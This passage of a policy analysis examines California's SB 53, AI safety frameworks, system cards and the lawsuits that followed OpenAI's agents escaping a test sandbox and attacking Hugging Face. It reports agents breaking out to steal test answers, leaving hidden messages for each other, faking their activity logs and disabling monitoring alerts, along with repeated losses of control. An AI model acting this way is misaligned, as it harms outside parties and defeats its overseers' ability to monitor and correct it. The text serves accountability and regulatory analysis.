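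The main argument for making a pause depend on rivals is that a careful company can't protect the public by stopping alone. If a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, attackers can use that one, and the careful company loses money and influence. This is a serious argument, but the condition also makes every company's promise depend on the least careful company. Suppose four developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model unless a rival has released one like it. If one of them breaks its promise, or a fifth company that promised nothing releases such a model, the others are all free to release theirs.

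Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called these changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* just as its models reach the highest levels. OpenAI says it wants to add its new safeguards and cover more of the training process, so the new version may well be stricter, but limits don't firmly bind a developer that can rewrite them when a model reaches them.

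### Why enforcement may lead to weaker promises

A law that enforces promises can discourage companies from making them. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue is considering promising a 30-day delay for any model that fails a certain test. The promise would bring it goodwill worth $5 million from customers and job applicants. There is a 10 per cent chance that the next model fails, in which case the delay would cost $164 million.

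Without a law, breaking the promise would cost the company $20 million in embarrassment. Making the promise would then cost it $2 million on average, so it would make the promise and break it if the model failed the test. If breaking the promise also brought $90 million in penalties, making it would cost $11 million on average, and the company would do better not to make it. In both cases, the company would release a model that failed the test without delaying it.

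Enforcement can also make a promise more valuable, because people have more reason to believe it. If goodwill rose to $20 million and the penalty to $150 million, the company would do best to make the promise and keep it. That would cost it $16.4 million on average, less than the $20 million in goodwill. So enforcement works if somebody rewards the company for a believable promise, but it isn't clear that enough customers would do so for AI safety.

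Developers' retreat from promises to pause isn't good evidence that SB 53 has had this effect. OpenAI and xAI changed their documents before Governor Newsom signed the Act, and Anthropic changed a policy it keeps separate from its legal framework. Competition explains these changes at least as well. The split between legal and voluntary documents fits the theory better than this retreat does.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear reasons. The Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks. But Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the Act only makes companies disclose what they intend to do, while managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance and demonstrated capabilities.

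Frequent revision also makes promises harder to check. According to its list of changes, Anthropic issued four versions of its policy in the first 20 months and then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many changes may have been minor, but anyone comparing a system card with the policy has to find out which version applied on the day of release.

### System cards as data

System cards don't follow a common format, and the name is used for very different kinds of document. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) describes OpenAI's system cards for its models, Google's model cards and separate safety documents, and 22 system cards in which Meta explains systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram.

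The numbers are also hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful for comparing the two OpenAI models, but nobody can compare them with Anthropic's unless both companies use the same requests. Readers also need to know how many tries the test allowed, because an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals.

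A reported rate is also hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI placed models in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did, but OpenAI didn't state the number of tests in its September announcement. If Astra went through 20 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, compared with about 0.3 per cent if it went through 1,000.

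A developer can also make a model look safer by reporting only tests with the safeguards switched on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that the model may be more dangerous if someone later finds a way around the safeguards. Outside testers might catch problems like this, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says these testers often get limited access, little information and little time. Some models also show signs of recognizing when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

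Before 2026, some developers published their reports late or not at all. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report by the time of deployment, so researchers could compare release and publication dates to see whether timeliness has improved.

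Developers also edit system cards after release. In September 2026 OpenAI added results from updated versions of some alignment tests to the Astra card and noted the date of the change. Without such a note, a later reader could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

### Standards that would make results comparable

Several proposals would make the reports easier to compare without setting a required level of safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about tests for chemical and biological dangers, so that outsiders can judge the whole process. It also discusses "audit cards", which would record the conditions of a test, such as the available computing power and any independent review.

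Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing how much access outside testers have to a model. At the lowest level, testers can only use the model and get minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its inner workings and get comprehensive information. With these labels, a reader could tell a thorough outside test from a quick trial of the finished product. However, giving testers more access also makes it harder to keep the model secure.

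*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes cards that would collect published results in one format and show which details are missing. The cards can contain only what developers or others have published and what has reached the shared database. The paper warns that a single format could crowd out other approaches and make one idea of a complete evaluation the standard. It also suggests linking the cards to preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they run a test. If developers had to list their tests in advance, they could not omit bad results unnoticed.

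SB 53 does not require any of these formats. New York's new AI office, which will be able to write reporting rules, might start by requiring developers to report four facts about each test: how many times they ran it, how many attempts the model or attacker had, whether the safeguards were on, and which version of the test they used. Readers could then judge how much weight to give OpenAI's result that Astra did not cheat.

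## The first AI cases under disclosure laws

SB 53 depends partly on what the state does when a developer seems to have broken a commitment or lost control of a model. California faced both situations in the first seven months after the Act took effect. Both cases involve OpenAI, and the state has not publicly used SB 53 against the company in either. Because the cases involve only one company and the accusations are still unproven, they are better evidence of how the law works than of how often developers break it.

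### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI was in effect saying that the model might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

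The framework calls for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. That would violate SB 53 as well as OpenAI's own promise.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

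The two readings lead to different results only for a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long, which is how OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, the state would need to show little more than the rating and the missing safeguards. If OpenAI is right, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, which would be hard because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure that autonomy.

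Nolan reports several objections to OpenAI's reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model.

The last objection seems the strongest. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often prefer the reading that is worse for whoever wrote it, partly because the writer could have made it clearer. A similar rule would suit safety frameworks, since a developer could otherwise escape its promises by writing them vaguely. But a framework isn't a contract, and no court seems to have decided how to read a framework under SB 53.

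The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have become public by early December. The office may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's explanation, or it may never have investigated. Other developers can't tell which, so they have learned little about how clearly they need to write their promises.

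The case shows that somebody reads these documents. The Midas Project found the apparent contradiction within days of the release by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published about the model, without a leak or an inspector. However, OpenAI was already publishing both kinds of document before 2026, so the Act mainly added the threat of a penalty. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

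OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53, so a similar accusation might be harder to make. The state would first have to show that a promise in the older document was still legally binding.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The second case began during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The company had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model got out, apparently without any human telling them to. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

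The timeline below draws on Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| June and July | Agents gain internet access, and about 700 of them join the attack on Hugging Face |
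| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |
| 10 August | A state official tells lawmakers that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold |
| Late August | The research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an outside inquiry |
| End of September | The attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
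| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI |

OpenAI was unlikely to warn in a system card that its agents might attack another company during a test. SB 53 also requires the public report only when a developer deploys a model, and one of these models was still unreleased. The part of the Act that seemed most likely to apply was therefore the requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

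### Why the attack may not have been reportable

The Act has four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena therefore focus on the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer. They divide it into three elements and note that an incident must meet all three.

**Deception.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to pass OpenAI's test. But Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. The public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

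The inquiry published in late August found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving the people who monitor it, so the case for this element is stronger than it was in July.

The Act exempts only tests designed to elicit the deception in question, so it would be a mistake to exempt every incident that happens during a test. The attack began during a test meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't designed it to find out whether the models would attack a real company. They think the incident therefore arguably meets the requirement that the behavior occur outside a test designed to elicit it.

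Arnold and Llerena consider a materially higher catastrophic risk the hardest element to meet. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It did show that the models had dangerous skills, but almost any improvement in a model's abilities could raise catastrophic risk in this sense.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. Under the Act, the incident must *demonstrate* a higher risk, but it need not have come close to killing anyone. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without being instructed to, and people could reasonably expect worse if more capable agents did the same to a hospital or a power company. But nobody has defined how much extra risk is "material".

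Requiring all three elements makes a report much less likely. Suppose a developer's lawyer thinks the incident has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the first element, 80 per cent for the second and 40 per cent for the third. If these chances are independent, the chance that the developer has to report is only about 26 per cent. A cautious company might report anyway, since the report is confidential and takes little effort to write, but the lawyer could honestly advise that the law probably doesn't require it.

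The test is also circular. Officials need information to judge whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk of a catastrophe, but they are entitled to it only if the incident did. Arnold and Llerena point out that the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke about two weeks before the outside inquiry was published, so the public evidence on deception was still limited. The office didn't sound any more inclined to require a report after the inquiry came out. It told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

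That is a fair account of what the legislature wrote, and few people would want every stolen password reported to a state emergency office. But it's hard to describe an attack by hundreds of escaped AI agents as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Mission Local also reported that SB 53 had not covered later disclosures of unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said there that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act.

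### Where the facts came from

Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require not much more than the date and a short summary, so the state would have learned little even from a compulsory report. The public would have learned even less, because the reports are confidential. Most of what outsiders know comes from the victim, OpenAI and an inquiry that OpenAI allowed.

Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it first. OpenAI then published its own account, which no disclosure law clearly required. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If this is true, a duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have produced an earlier warning. But OpenAI had noticed irregular activity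 in May, and one of the most important questions about the case is why it failed to recognize the problem for so long.

The outside inquiry didn't answer it. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events from 26 June to 13 July, 18 days that began well after the first signs of trouble. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organization.

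These limits resemble the problem with auditors who depend on the companies they audit. METR and Redwood could publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the faked logs, so the inquiry was much more than public relations. But OpenAI decided which questions they could ask, and it excluded the ones most likely to show that its managers were at fault.

State investigators don't have to accept such limits. After California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to his complaint. Bonta alleges the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

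The figure of 80 doesn't measure how dangerous the incidents were, since "losing control" could cover anything from a brief breach of a test's rules to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But an incident reporting law should be able to produce this kind of number, and this one came from an investigation with subpoenas.

### Had OpenAI reached its own highest risk level?

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level.

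Parts of the attack fit OpenAI's definition of that level well. The definition includes devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. The agents had the goal of solving a test, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the sandbox, and worked out for themselves how to break into another company.

The definition also depends on how well protected the target was and how new the method was, so the attack alone doesn't settle the question. Arnold and Llerena list relevant questions from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and how strongly the instructions pushed the models to succeed. A clever escape from a badly built sandbox would be weaker evidence than the same escape from a good one.

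OpenAI later found that Astra was at the Critical level, but that doesn't establish that the models behind the July attack were also at that level. Even if one of them was, the state might not have had a clear case under SB 53, because the promise to halt isn't in the document that OpenAI presents as its legal framework.

### California sues under older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws that aren't specific to AI. The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisances. The commentator Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, lists the same two bodies of law in a summary of the complaint. The state therefore doesn't appear to be suing under SB 53, its AI disclosure law, although the case is largely about whether an AI developer told the truth about safety.

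According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI misled the public with assurances of four kinds:

- that it tested experimental models under strict control
- that it oversaw those tests constantly
- that it monitored its models robustly
- that its sandboxes were secure enough to keep the models from breaking out and doing damage.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also describes other attacks by its agents, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

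An assurance of "robust" monitoring is close to puffery, since companies can disagree about what counts as robust. An assurance of constant oversight is easier to disprove, and it would be hard to defend if OpenAI learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim. The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, so much will depend on the company's exact words and whether they referred to the tests that went wrong.

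Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he cites the company's October report that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Disclosure can therefore support other kinds of law, since a court can compare what a company promised with what it later admitted. But using disclosures this way also gives companies a reason to admit less, because a developer that never studied whether its agents could disable monitoring would have no such report for a state to quote.

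OpenAI told reporters that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). These steps are relevant to how a judge should treat the company now, but they don't answer the allegation that its earlier assurances were false, which OpenAI will presumably have to address in court.

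### What the older laws add

Bonta could have brought some of these accusations under SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the framework the Act requires, breaking them would violate OpenAI's duty to comply with that framework. The state may have avoided SB 53 because the Act covers only statements about catastrophic risk and excuses reasonable ones made in good faith. Bonta may add a claim under SB 53 later, since the wider investigation could uncover more evidence.

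The remedies are another likely reason. SB 53 lets the state seek penalties after a violation, but Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models. According to Vinyas, Bonta is asking for an injunction against unfair practices, an order to end the public nuisance, repayment of money and the surrender of profits, as well as penalties.

| | SB 53 | Bonta's suit |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer did wrong | Broke its framework, failed to publish or report, or made a false statement about catastrophic risk | Misled the public, acted unfairly or created a public nuisance |
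| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Can a court order safer conduct? | The Act's penalty section doesn't provide for it | Bonta is asking for this |

The lower penalty could still add up to more than SB 53's maximum. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business are both defendants, so the penalties for 200 violations by each would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The total was that high because there were a huge number of marketing communications and the courts counted each one separately. Nobody knows how a court would count false assurances about AI testing.

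The nuisance claim goes furthest beyond disclosure. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing itself endangers people and businesses with internet-connected devices. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be liable even if it had described its testing honestly. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit this way and objects to the public having to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

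A nuisance case would fill the largest gap in SB 53, which is that a developer can take almost any risk its framework permits. But courts have usually applied nuisance law to things like pollution and blocked roads, and a judge may doubt that a risk of future cyberattacks is similar enough. The case could also take years. In a reply to Vinyas, Garrett Baker thought it would probably be too slow to have any effect unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can issue before trial.

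### The other states

Other states have also used general laws against deception. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman personally under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to the Attorney General's summary, the suit accuses them of putting speed and profit ahead of safety and of "falsely assuring users it was safe" to use ChatGPT.

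On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with long identical passages and the same outside lawyers. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note that many of the claims echo earlier ones against Meta. The suits mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice and damage to children. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product.

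Vinyas explains that most of these suits use the incidents with escaped agents to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers about safety, while California treats the owners of the attacked computers and the public as victims. Some states ask for more specific orders than California does, ranging from a duty to disclose incidents to a halt on testing or developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

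None of these states has a law like SB 53. A state can therefore punish false safety claims without one, as long as the company has made claims. SB 53 should improve on this by preventing developers from staying silent, but the Hugging Face attack showed how much the Act still lets them withhold.

### How to repair incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena would start with a lower threshold for reporting. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one even if nobody was hurt. Deception would be enough to require a report, but incidents without it could also require one. More generally, a developer would report events that show unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in fields like biology and hacking, or a failure of its safety measures.

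A rule like this would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack, and it might have covered many of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. California would then have to handle a large number of reports, most of them probably minor, which vehicle regulators have struggled to do even with decades of experience. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later, once it has dealt with the problem or if officials ask for one.

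A lower threshold can also make careful companies look dangerous. Suppose one developer loses control of its agents 80 times and its monitoring catches 90 per cent of cases, while another loses control 200 times and catches 20 per cent. The first reports 72 incidents and the second 40. If officials or journalists compare the totals, they will blame the safer company, and both companies will have a reason to monitor less.

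Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger when a law requires companies to report the results of risk assessments but sets no minimum for the assessments. They propose minimum requirements and would let companies submit some reports anonymously or in combined form. A minimum standard for monitoring would also be useful, because developers can report only the incidents they notice.

Arnold and Llerena also want laws to focus less on release day and more on models the public can't yet use. Developers are usually the first to run their strongest models, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as in the Hugging Face test. California already collects confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws limit how officials can share such information. They would let states pass it to governors, legislators and the federal government, which has more expertise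 in national security.

Finally, officials need the power to ask questions. No form written in advance could have covered everything that mattered in July, such as when OpenAI first noticed the escape, whether there had been similar incidents, and what it would change before restarting the tests. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have investigative powers and a narrow power to update the reporting rules as the technology changes. Bonta's trouble with his subpoenas suggests that investigative powers won't help much unless officials can also make a company answer promptly.

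Some critics of SB 53 think SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, would have been a better law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request and did not require proof of deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have made much the same argument about that element, the hardest to prove. SB 1047's yearly outside audits might have made more difference if the auditors had examined how the company ran its tests.

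Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim and had an obvious interest in being right about his own bill. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing it. Khanna thought the federal government should regulate the kind of training he blamed for the incident.

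Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, publicly called for a stronger SB 53 after the attack. Perhaps they learned something from it. A more cynical explanation is that stricter reporting would now be a small burden for OpenAI and a larger one for its rivals, because OpenAI already has its own system for identifying and disclosing misaligned behavior, and a smaller developer would have to build one. The Act's $500 million revenue threshold wouldn't protect small rivals, because the duty to report incidents applies to every frontier developer.

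One weakness of the cynical explanation is that a broad reporting duty would bring plenty of unwelcome attention to OpenAI, which has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The company's motives also matter less than the details of what it supports. OpenAI could easily fill in a standard form requiring a date and a summary. It would be much less comfortable with investigators who could choose their own questions, particularly if they asked about the weeks before 26 June.
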